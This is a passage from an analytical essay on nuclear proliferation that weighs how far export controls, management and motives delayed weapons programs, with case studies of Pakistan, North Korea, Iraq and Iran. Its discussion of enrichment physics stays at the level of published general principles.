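These choices barely affect the result. Using the 2006 date lowers the later average from 17 years to 16, and including Argentina would only add a seventh failure. Pakistan's date matters more, because its 18 years run to 1990 but it did not test openly until 1998. Using 1998 raises the average to 20.

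A bigger weakness is that the later average rests on only three widely spread completion times: 5, 18 and 29. If the ten completion times were split at random into groups of seven and three, the group of three would average at least as long as the later programs did about once in 15 splits. The fall in the success rate is harder to explain by chance. If the six failures were distributed at random among the 16 projects with a known outcome, all six would be in the later group only about once in 95 tries.

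But a failed project was not necessarily a slow one. Syria's lasted six years and Iraq's nine, and both ended after military attacks. South Korea quit after eight. Any of the three might have finished if it had continued for the 15 years Israel needed. A fairer measure is the total number of years governments spent on projects, including failed ones, divided by the number of first bombs they produced. The early states spent a combined 53 years and produced seven first bombs, or about eight years for each. The later states spent 159 years, counting Iran's first 26, and produced three, or 53 years for each. Even without Libya, whose program made little progress for long stretches, the later figure is 42.

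### What else changed after 1970

Tighter controls may have slowed nuclear programs. After the suppliers' cartel formed in the mid-1970s, a state that could no longer buy a finished enrichment or reprocessing plant had to collect the parts one by one, often under false pretenses, or learn to make them. The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay*, an article in *Security Studies*, that supply-side controls have this kind of secondary effect even when they fail to stop a program.

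Half of the later projects began before the cartel did, but most of their work came afterward, so this counts only a little against the explanation that denial slowed them. South Africa counts more against it, because the country finished in five years despite growing isolation. However, it had begun developing its own enrichment process before 1974, so the five years Hymans counts leave out some of its work.

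Early programs faced denial too. In 1946 Congress barred the American government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Britain tested a bomb six years later. The Soviet Union withdrew its help from China in 1960, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Each country succeeded less than ten years after losing its most important partner, so any delay caused by the denial can't have lasted decades.

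Hymans rules out two technical explanations for the slowdown, inexperience and the choice between uranium and plutonium. All the later states except Libya and North Korea had run at least a research reactor before deciding to seek the bomb, whereas the Americans, Soviets and British were starting in an entirely new field. Most states tried both uranium and plutonium, and the Manhattan Project finished a bomb of each kind at almost the same time.

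He also considers leaders' will, the NPT, alliances, military threats and economic resources, and finds each useful but insufficient. But the early and later states differ so much that a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. Five of the seven early states were great powers, and they took under six years on average. The other two, India and Israel, took 10 and 15 years. Their average of 12.5 is much closer to the later group's 17. Among successful states that were not great powers, the slowdown was therefore about five years instead of ten, based on two cases before 1970 and three after.

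### Weak institutions and weak motives

Hymans himself blames management. Building a bomb requires many scientists and technicians to do exacting work for years with enthusiasm and care. He argues that they do this well only if their leaders respect their professional standards. Where state institutions are weak, nothing prevents a ruler from interfering, and some rulers have unintentionally damaged their own programs this way.

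Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics*, a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programs, also connects their failure to weak state institutions. Alexander Montgomery draws on several studies in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) to argue that personalist regimes, in which power depends on one ruler rather than institutions, seek nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but succeed less often. He makes an exception for military regimes.

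The theory that respect for professional standards helps nuclear programs succeed does not easily explain the Soviet Union, which finished in four years under Stalin, with the head of the secret police in charge. It can explain that result only if Soviet scientists enjoyed more respect than their situation suggests. The theory also risks circularity, because it is easy to find bad management in a program already known to have failed. Pakistan succeeded despite rivalry between its plutonium and uranium projects and almost no oversight of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the centrifuge work. Poor management seems more likely to slow a program than to end it.

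Weak motives could also slow a program, because a government that does not much want the bomb puts little money or effort into it. Montgomery thinks Libya may have wanted its program partly as a bargaining chip, and that Brazil never had a clear reason to go beyond a limited effort. Weak motives help explain some of the failures, but not why Pakistan took 18 years and North Korea 29, since both had strong reasons to want the bomb.

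If anything, the last states to start nuclear programs should have been the most committed. Miller's selection effect implies that states that started despite the threat of American sanctions were either less exposed to them or wanted the weapon more. Neither would slow a program. Motives therefore explain a good part of the lower success rate, but much less of the longer time programs took.

### The case that controls stopped mattering

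Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, thinks technology stopped being a serious obstacle decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state can now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. His argument starts with the centrifuge having made enrichment much easier.

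The older method was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a uranium gas against a membrane with microscopic holes. At a given temperature, a molecule's speed is proportional to 1/√mass, so molecules containing the lighter isotope move slightly faster. The molecules weigh 349 and 352 units, so the difference in speed is √(352/349) − 1, or about 0.4 percent. As a result, a slightly larger share of the lighter molecules hit the membrane and pass through. Each pass enriches the gas only very slightly, so a plant making bomb material needs about a thousand of these enormous stages in a row.

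A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins in a vacuum, with its wall moving at up to a kilometer per second. The spin presses heavier molecules closer to the wall than lighter ones. Gas flowing up one part of the tube and down another repeats this small separation many times inside a single machine, much as a distilling column strengthens alcohol, so a plant needs only a hundred stages or fewer. Kemp told students at MIT in 2025 that because each machine holds very little gas, operators can also switch a centrifuge plant from reactor fuel to bomb material in about a day, whereas a diffusion plant needs about a year.

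The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of it with a small centrifuge plant. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would make enough material for a bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria, and run on a single diesel generator. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

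The comparison overstates the centrifuge's advantage a little, because Oak Ridge could supply about 20 bombs a year. But Kemp's lecture also compares plants of equal output, and roughly 2,500 centrifuges would match Oak Ridge in about 25,000 square feet, less than one-seventieth of the floor area. A small plant costs $20 million, so a control that doubled its price would add another $20 million, which very few governments would notice in a military budget. If price were all that mattered, raising costs would have become nearly useless against this step of a weapons program.

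Kemp tested the claim against the history of centrifuge efforts in some twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries obtained centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and that several others could have.

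They were also quick. Kemp said in his lecture that they took about 24 months on average to go from nothing to a design good enough for a bomb-making plant. Australia took the longest, about six years, but its team never had more than six people, and none had worked on anything similar. Kemp compares the engineering work to three or four doctoral dissertations.

The two years for a centrifuge cover only research and development, while the 17 years for a bomb also include building the plant, making the uranium gas, running the machines and designing a weapon. Kemp's successful cases also include countries such as Italy, Sweden and Australia, whose engineers worked within capable institutions and whose governments never built a bomb. These cases show that a competent team can develop a centrifuge easily, but they are weaker evidence about Libya.

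Kemp accepts much of this. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that knowing how to run a research program was still hard, and that internal institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He said technology barriers can make those internal problems worse. He also thinks controls still help restrict access to better centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. Even advanced countries struggle to build centrifuges that last. Most of Japan's eventually broke, and Brazil has had similar trouble. But this may not matter to a government that wants a few bombs, because it does not need centrifuges that can compete commercially for decades.

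### What the Khan network's customers bought

Montgomery draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same technology. He divides its spread into four stages: diffusion, in which new users gain access to a device or its plans; adoption, in which they put it into production; integration, in which they change their existing systems to use it; and stabilization, in which other states try to contain or reverse the spread. Export controls work mostly at the first stage, so a program can get past them and still fail later.

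Montgomery argues that Khan's network slowed most of its customers down, although many accounts treat it as a shortcut to the bomb. In the 1970s Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took them to Pakistan. He later sold parts and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq turned him down because it feared a sting, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

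The stolen plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. They also lacked the tacit knowledge that engineers acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The plans might give a dimension without explaining why the designers chose it or how far a machinist could safely depart from it. A team that had developed its own machine would have learned both from its failed attempts.

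The design was also difficult. Every spinning tube has critical speeds at which vibrations can tear it apart. A subcritical centrifuge is short and slow enough to stay below the first of these speeds. Khan's supercritical design joined several tubes with flexible bellows, which let it separate more uranium but required it to pass safely through critical speeds. Pakistan had been planning a simpler subcritical machine, and switching to Khan's plans forced it to redo its enrichment program. Kemp estimates that the resulting design took six years, compared with an average of two for home-grown subcritical ones.

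Those four extra years are probably the clearest measured delay in the literature, but export controls were only part of the cause. Pakistan chose the harder machine because stolen plans looked like a shortcut. Even the simple one might have taken it longer than the average two years, because its industry was weaker than most in Kemp's survey. Export controls mattered once Pakistan needed parts, many of which it could not make. Western suppliers could not openly sell them for a weapons program, so Khan had to build a covert purchasing network.

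If no foreign parts had been available at all, Pakistan might have stuck to the simpler centrifuge and finished sooner. Controls that let some parts through can keep a program working on a sophisticated imported design that it struggles to copy, when a complete cutoff would have forced it to use a cruder one that its own workshops could produce. Whether that would have happened in Pakistan is guesswork, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that tighter controls always cause more delay.

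Iran and Libya inherited the bad design and were even less able to fix it. Khan later complained that they lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. They received incomplete plans and used and broken parts. Iran recognized the machine was poor, but did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009, more than twenty years after Khan's first offer.

Buying from Khan's network also exposed the buyers. All of its customers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for. By 2000 the American and British agencies knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. By 2003 they had infiltrated the network thoroughly enough to track a cargo of parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and have it stopped on the way to Libya. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the network's centrifuges helped sabotage Iran's enrichment plant, including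 through the Stuxnet computer virus.

Kemp's figures on secrecy support this part of Montgomery's argument, though Kemp uses them to show how easily states can hide centrifuges. American intelligence learned of Iran's program about six years after it began, and of Libya's after 16, in both cases by watching people connected with Pakistan's program. China's home-built program stayed hidden for about 21 years. US intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after its first plant, although the United States watched no country more closely. Soviet secrecy was much tighter than Libya's, which could explain part of the difference, but foreign purchases clearly gave the agencies something to follow.

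Kemp and Montgomery disagree about how easy centrifuge plants are to find. Kemp says a centrifuge plant emits almost nothing, uses about as much power as an office building, and gives off no suspicious heat. Montgomery replies that heat probably revealed Kangson, a suspected enrichment site in North Korea. One suspected site does not refute Kemp's general claim, particularly since most of the programs on Kemp's list went unnoticed for longer than it takes to develop a centrifuge.

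North Korea also made better use of Khan's help than his other customers did. It chose a superior Pakistani centrifuge, the P-2, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, though an order for aluminum tubes had given others an early clue. Its 2006 test used plutonium, so Khan's network did not speed up the first explosion, and trouble with centrifuges can't have delayed it. A control on one part of a program adds to *T* only if delaying that part delays the whole program.

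Montgomery calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for nonproliferation on balance. That is persuasive for Libya, which never got a working enrichment plant, and reasonable for Iran up to 2009. It is weak for Pakistan, which got its bomb, and for North Korea, where enrichment has probably enlarged the arsenal. Montgomery shows that having access to a technology falls far short of mastering it. He gives less support to the idea that denial slowed these programs, because the badly prepared buyers would have struggled with the machines even if every sale had been legal.

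### How much delay to credit to denial

Denial and bad management do not simply add up. Suppose a program must solve *n* problems, denial creates *k* more, and the organization takes an average of *t* years to deal with each. Then

*T* = (*n* + *k*) × *t*,

and denial adds *k* × *t*. The same control therefore costs a badly run program more time than a well-run one, which is what Kemp meant when he said that technology barriers can make internal problems worse.

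In an invented example that roughly reproduces Hymans's averages, a program has 20 problems to solve and denial adds 5 more. A good organization takes 0.3 years to solve each problem, and a bad one takes 0.7.

| | No denial | Denial | Added by denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run program | 6 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Badly run program | 14 years | 17.5 years | 3.5 years |

A program with both bad management and denial takes 11.5 years longer than one with neither. Bad management alone would add 8 years and denial alone 1.5, while the remaining 2 arise only when both are present. Someone who saw only a fast program from the 1940s and a slow one from the 1970s could easily attribute all 11.5 years to denial.

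The evidence suggests that denial delayed most programs that kept going by a few years, though its effect cannot be neatly separated from other causes. Pakistan's centrifuge took about four years longer than a simple design usually does, and only part of that was due to denial. Successful states that were not great powers took about five years longer after 1970 than before, but that figure also includes the effects of management and everything else that changed. It may be too low because it leaves out projects that never finished. Still, nothing in the record justifies attributing the full ten-year gap between Hymans's averages to controls. For a capable state content with a simple centrifuge, the delay may have been close to zero.

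Even a few years of delay can matter, because a war, an agreement or a new government may end an unfinished program. Jenkins notes that Kemp himself wants to keep controls because they force states to develop centrifuges on their own and spend time fixing the problems that follow.

### How a barrier wears out

American officials worried about the centrifuge long before most states could build one. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how it went from a mostly abandoned wartime method to a leading proliferation concern. In 1954, the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, although the machines would have needed many years to make enough uranium for one bomb (National Security Archive, 2015). The German and Dutch programs that later alarmed American officials were commercial, and documents at the National Security Archive show that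 they were unclassified. By the time the United States pressed its allies for secrecy, engineers in several countries already understood the principle.

Denial became much less effective once enrichment no longer required an enormous, expensive plant. Kemp points out that countries' own industrial abilities have also grown, while the technology needed for a basic weapon has stayed the same. Many workshops now use machine tools well ahead of the 1950s state of the art. In his view, the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, just as suppliers were organizing a cartel to defend it.

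A simple calculation shows how such a barrier erodes. Let *R* be the level of technical ability that a project requires and *A* the level a state has now. If the state's ability grows at a steady rate *g* and better methods reduce the requirement at a rate *h*, the barrier lasts

ln(*R*/*A*) / (*g* + *h*) years.

A state with a fifth of the necessary ability, growing at 5 percent a year, needs about 32 years to catch up if the requirement stays the same, and about 16 if the requirement also falls by 5 percent a year. A new method that cuts the requirement by four-fifths removes the barrier immediately, and the centrifuge cut the floor space needed for enrichment by even more than that. A control can therefore work well for years and then stop working without anyone breaking the rules.

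Predictions based only on what was technically possible have been too pessimistic. In Time's *Atoms at Retail*, written when the fear was that Mao, Castro and Nasser would get the bomb, Senator Albert Gore warned that centrifuges had already put weapons-grade material within reach of many nations. Most of those nations never made any. A falling *R* lets more governments build the bomb, but they must still want it and know how to run a large project.

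Governments can also strengthen nuclear export controls after they fail. Montgomery notes that they did so after discovering Iraq's secret program following the 1991 Gulf War, and again after exposing Khan's network. He expects them to respond the same way to 3-D printing, which might let a state make centrifuge parts from digital files. The files are easy to send, but printing the parts takes skill and special machines, and a buyer must still order the right metal powder, some of which is already controlled. Orders for special steel powder could then alert intelligence agencies, as orders for aluminum tubes once did.

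Fixing gaps in controls helps only while the new controls cover something the state still needs from abroad. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* applies similar reasoning to AI, where the compute needed for a given capability also falls. It treats export controls and limits on cloud access as ways to gain limited time, because falling costs make the capability worth acquiring for more and more actors.

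## Nuclear programs that continued at high cost

Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran each ran a nuclear program for a decade or more despite foreign opposition. Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear arsenals. War and inspections stopped Iraq before it had a bomb. Iran has worked on enrichment for about four decades, at enormous cost, and is not known to have decided to build a weapon.

None of the four has published full accounts, so outsiders estimate costs from staff numbers, plant size or an assumed share of the military budget. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Popular figures also tend to mix the cost of the program itself (*C* in the decision rule) with the losses from penalties (*S*).

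### Pakistan

Pakistan had a strong motive to build a bomb before anyone tried to stop it. In December 1971 it lost a war with India and, as a result, lost East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where more than half its people lived. The following month its new president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's scientists in Multan and asked them to build a bomb. He had said in 1965 that if India built one, Pakistanis would eat grass or go hungry to get their own. Physics Today describes India's 1974 test as the spur to Pakistan's program, but Bhutto's decision came two years earlier, so the test is a better explanation for the program's urgency than for its start.

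Pakistan's original plan relied on plutonium and therefore on foreign suppliers. Canada, which had built a power reactor in Karachi, stopped sending fuel and parts in 1976. France agreed that year to supply a plant for extracting plutonium, then backed out in 1978 under American pressure. These cutoffs held back the plutonium route, and Pakistan had no plutonium-production reactor of its own until 1998. But by the time France withdrew, Abdul Qadeer Khan was already building centrifuges to enrich uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad. In 1983 Pakistani engineers began "cold tests", in which they set off a weapon's conventional explosives without its uranium core.

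The cost of Pakistan's program is poorly known. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), an advocacy group, estimated that Pakistan spent about $1 billion on its arsenal in 2019, or 0.3 percent of national income. That estimate depends on ICAN's assumption that nuclear weapons take a tenth of the military budget. It is also a poor guide to the 1980s, when the program was smaller but the economy was only about $30 billion a year. A hypothetical program costing $300 million a year would have taken 1 percent of that.

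The American penalties were probably larger, but the United States set them aside for most of the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help. It had cut off most aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was importing enrichment technology. That December the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan. In 1981 Congress permitted a waiver, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell it 40 F-16 fighters. From 1985 the Pressler Amendment barred aid unless the president certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents kept certifying this until October 1990, when the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and George H. W. Bush declined.

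Pakistan then lost more than half a billion dollars a year, around 1.5 percent of its national income, along with F-16s it had already started paying for. By Jacques Hymans's count, it had just completed its bomb. In the years when Pakistan was paying for the program, the penalty *S* was close to zero, and American aid freed up money for other things. When the penalty returned, Pakistan had little left to give up except the weapon itself. It reportedly stopped making highly enriched uranium for a while in the early 1990s, which suggests that the pressure had some effect, but it kept what it had already made.

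India tested nuclear weapons again on May 11 and 13, 1998. President Clinton offered Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif money and the disputed aircraft if Pakistan did not test. Sharif had reason to consider the offer because Pakistan was close to default, but Pakistan tested on May 28 and 30. On the day of the first test, his government froze foreign-currency bank accounts to prevent a run on them. New American sanctions took effect automatically, but Washington began easing them within months and dropped most of them after September 11, 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

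### North Korea

North Korea has faced American troops across its southern border since the Korean War ended in 1953, and until 1991 it also faced American nuclear weapons. Around 1990 it lost its main patron, when Moscow recognized South Korea and ended subsidized trade. A famine in the mid-1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of North Koreans, yet the government still maintained one of the world's largest armies. This is good evidence, independent of the nuclear program, that the government was determined.

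Suppliers had little to withhold from North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which began operating in 1986. It follows a British design from the 1950s whose details were public. It runs on natural uranium, which North Korea mines, and uses graphite to slow the neutrons, so it needs neither enriched fuel nor imported heavy water. Export controls hardly affect *C* or *T* for a reactor like this. Suppliers could withhold more when North Korea turned to centrifuges. Montgomery thinks that better handling of the intelligence from its order for aluminum tubes could have constrained the enrichment program.

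An agreement restrained North Korea's program more visibly than any denial did. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its Yongbyon reactor and stopped building two much larger ones in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The Yongbyon reactor could make about six kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, so the eight-year freeze prevented the production of about eight bombs' worth. The two larger reactors, which might have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year, were never finished. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

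In 2012 South Korean officials put the total cost of North Korea's nuclear program, excluding missiles, at $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion. ICAN estimated that North Korea spent about $620 million on nuclear weapons in 2019 alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless spending rose steeply after 2012. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how to price North Korean labor in dollars, since the state pays its engineers and construction soldiers almost nothing. ICAN assumed that North Korea spends 35 percent of its national income on the military and 6 percent of that on nuclear weapons, or about 2 percent of national income. Halving or doubling the assumed 6 percent would halve or double the estimate.

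The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test and tightened them after later ones. Daniel Salisbury calls them one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history. The harshest measures came in 2016 and 2017, when the Council banned the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capped its oil imports. Exports fell from about $1.8 billion in 2017 to about $240 million in 2018. The loss was roughly 5 percent of national income, more than double ICAN's figure for spending on the nuclear program. But North Korea had already carried out all six of its nuclear tests by 2018.

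North Korea replaced some of the lost income with crime. Its ships took on smuggled oil at sea, and its hackers stole cryptocurrency. The FBI attributes a single theft of about $1.5 billion in February 2025 to them, more than twice ICAN's estimate of a year's nuclear spending. From 2023 North Korea also sold large quantities of ammunition to Russia for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Gheorghe's theory predicts this kind of breakdown in enforcement when great-power rivalry intensifies.

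North Korea's arsenal is still growing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had about 60 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier, according to *北 핵탄두 1년 새 10개 늘어 60개 추정* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper 메트로신문. In August President Trump put the number at 57. Yonhap's *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament the next day that the usual estimate was 80 to 120. Ahn later said this range came from a private research institute, according to IANS's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026), so it is not an official military assessment.

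This growth also bears on Hymans's theory that weak institutions hold nuclear programs back. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a discussion of his book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Michael Chase of the US Naval War College asked whether the quality of management also determines how well a state can enlarge an existing arsenal. The theory fits well with the 29 years North Korea took to build its first bomb, but not with its addition of about ten warheads in a year, unless its management has improved greatly. More likely, repeating a working process demands much less of an organization than getting it to work the first time.

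### Iraq

Saddam Hussein wanted Iraq to lead the Arab world and saw Israel and Iran as enemies. Iraq fought Iran from 1980 to 1988. Iraq's nuclear effort at first centered on Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad and that would have operated under international inspection. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, before it started up.

The strike ended the open program and was followed by a larger, secret one. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in 1994, later said that the program had employed 400 people and invested $400 million before the attack, and grew to 7,000 people and $10 billion afterward. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also concludes from Iraqi sources that the attack turned a drifting effort into a determined one. Defenders of the strike reply that without it, Saddam might have had a working reactor and a stock of plutonium when he invaded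 Kuwait in 1990. These views can both be true, because inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to divert plutonium from Osirak unnoticed, but Saddam could have expelled them in a crisis.

Hamza's $10 billion figure is uncertain. Some of his claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 American invasion proved wrong, and any dollar figure depends on the exchange rate used. Iraq's official rate valued the dinar at more than three dollars, but it traded for a small fraction of that on the black market. If the figure is right, the program cost about $1 billion a year, or 2 percent of an economy of very roughly $50 billion. The war with Iran probably cost more than $10 billion in a single year, so the nuclear program was a modest expense for Saddam.

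After losing the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium with calutrons, a method the United States had dropped soon after the Second World War. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them with a voltage and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve. At a given voltage and field, the curve's radius is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so the radii for uranium-235 and uranium-238 differ by √(238/235) − 1, or about 0.6 percent. In a machine with a radius of 1.2 meters, the two beams are about 15 millimeters apart after half a circle, far enough for a collector to catch them separately.

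A calutron separates the isotopes very well in one pass, but its beam carries only a tiny amount of material, and much of the uranium ends up on the walls of the machine. The Manhattan Project needed more than a thousand calutrons and a huge supply of electricity. The method's great advantage for Iraq was that its principles were published and export controls barely covered the magnets, pumps and power supplies. Iraqi factories could also make many of the parts. Export controls helped push Iraq toward an expensive and slow technology, which is the intended effect of raising costs.

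By 1991 Iraq's calutrons had produced just over a kilogram of uranium, with an average enrichment below 10 percent. A simple bomb needs about 25 kilograms at around 90 percent. Iraq had also tried gaseous diffusion and largely given it up. It began a covert centrifuge program in the summer of 1987. According to Physics Today, the program floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped Iraq build a modified version of an old Urenco centrifuge. Iraq tested it only days before the American-led attack of January 1991.

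Bad management may explain part of this record. Iraq is one of Hymans's main examples of a program damaged by its own ruler, although Gaurav Kampani, another contributor to the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, doubts that meddling leaders account for the failures. Iraq's choice of technology gives his view some support, because even well-managed scientists would have struggled to produce a bomb quickly using calutrons.

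Cost did not end Iraq's nuclear program, and Iraq faced almost no penalty for it before August 1990. The United States favored Iraq over Iran for most of the 1980s and did not impose sanctions over the program. The 1990 embargo was a response to the invasion of Kuwait. Saddam then ordered a crash effort to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel of Iraq's research reactors, but coalition bombing interrupted it in January 1991. Estimates of how far Iraq then was from a weapon range from about a year to several years.

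The bombers missed much of the program because nobody outside Iraq knew about it. Inspectors had regularly visited the main nuclear site without finding the secret work. UN teams with much wider powers found the calutrons only after the war, at one point photographing trucks carrying them away. The inspectors then destroyed or removed what was left. Chase argued in the roundtable that slow programs give other governments ample time, so they need not attack preventively. Iraq is an awkward case for that view because other governments didn't know about the secret work and so couldn't use the time to respond.

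American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and never restarted it. They also thought Saddam wanted first to end the sanctions, which had blocked nearly all oil exports until 1996, and hoped to return to weapons work later. Sanctions on that scale may therefore have deterred a restart. But Iraq had also lost a war, its plants had been destroyed, and inspectors had access to almost everything. These conditions were far more severe than any that export controls create.

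### Iran

Iran first pursued nuclear technology under the shah. The government that replaced him after the 1979 revolution revived the program in the 1980s, during the war with Iraq, which was attacking Iranian troops with chemical weapons and seeking a nuclear bomb. Prestige became a motive too. Physics Today describes how President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, elected in 2005, used centrifuges to win support at home, and how efforts to keep the technology from Iran helped make it a symbol of power.

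Iran has always maintained that it enriches uranium for civilian purposes, but its only power reactor, at Bushehr, already gets its fuel from Russia. That is a better objection than the one critics make about price, which is that Iran could buy reactor fuel more cheaply. Enrichment is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. According to Physics Today, even if enriching at home cost three times the market price, the electricity would become less than 10 percent more expensive.

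In the 1990s, American pressure led Russia to drop plans to sell Iran a centrifuge plant and China to cancel a plant for making uranium gas. Iran built the gas plant itself, at Isfahan, using Chinese designs, and bought centrifuge parts from Khan's network. An opposition group revealed the secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. The Stuxnet computer worm probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and assassins killed several nuclear scientists. These attacks slowed the program, but it kept growing. Iran ran its first full chain of 164 centrifuges in April 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

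Designing a weapon is separate from enriching uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor compliance with the NPT, concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons design effort until the end of 2003 and done some scattered work until 2009. American intelligence agencies also dated the halt to 2003. Iran's nuclear program had just become public and the United States had just invaded neighboring Iraq, so fear of attack probably contributed to the halt. Iran also suspended enrichment in 2003 but resumed it in January 2006. In the terms used for nuclear programs, Iran went back from pursuit to exploration.

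Sanctions have cost Iran far more than its nuclear plants. Bushehr cost nearly $11 billion by a common estimate, and the enrichment plants, whose costs Iran does not publish, were probably much cheaper. In a 2013 Carnegie Endowment report, Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour put Iran's losses in oil revenue and foreign investment at well over $100 billion. In 2015 the US Treasury estimated that sanctions had cost Iran $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012, which works out to roughly a tenth of national income each year. Both figures depend on guesses about how much oil Iran would otherwise have sold and at what price. The Treasury also had a reason to show that its sanctions were powerful.

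These losses, together with an offer to end them, did change Iranian policy. Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, accepted extensive inspections and limited enrichment to 3.67 percent. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began breaking the limits a year later, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent.

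Sixty percent sounds well short of the 90 percent that weapons designers prefer, but most of the work lies at the beginning. Physics Today gives the standard formula for the effort of enrichment:

effort = *P* × *V*(*x*ₚ) + *W* × *V*(*x*w) − *F* × *V*(*x*f), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

*P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each *x* is the enrichment of that material. *V* measures separation, not the value of a weapon. Making 1 kilogram at 90 percent from material at 60 percent takes 1.75 kilograms of feed and about 2.2 units of work if the waste is still at 20 percent. Producing that feed from natural uranium had already taken about 219 units, so the last step is only about 1 percent of the total. Nearly three-quarters of the work has already been done when uranium reaches the 2015 limit of 3.67 percent, which is why the agreement restricted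 the size of Iran's stock as well as its enrichment level.

When Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, by the IAEA's estimate, enough for some ten bombs if enriched further. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that over 12 days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the IAEA only the day before the war began, and the agency had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. This uncertainty matters because uranium at 60 percent needs little further enrichment for use in a bomb. In principle, a single chain of 164 old centrifuges could turn it into enough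 material for one bomb in about five months.

The UN restored its sanctions on Iran in September 2025. On February 28, 2026, during negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The truce collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

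By November, inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. *UN watchdog raises ‘serious proliferation concern’ over Iranian nuclear facilities* (Shapiro, 2026) quotes an IAEA report that called the agency's lack of information about Iran's nuclear material "a matter of serious proliferation concern". *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026) reported on November 19 that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded that Iran restore access. On December 6, Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 percent ceiling on enrichment, which would be stricter than the 2015 limit, saying that no binding treaty contains such a ceiling, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026).

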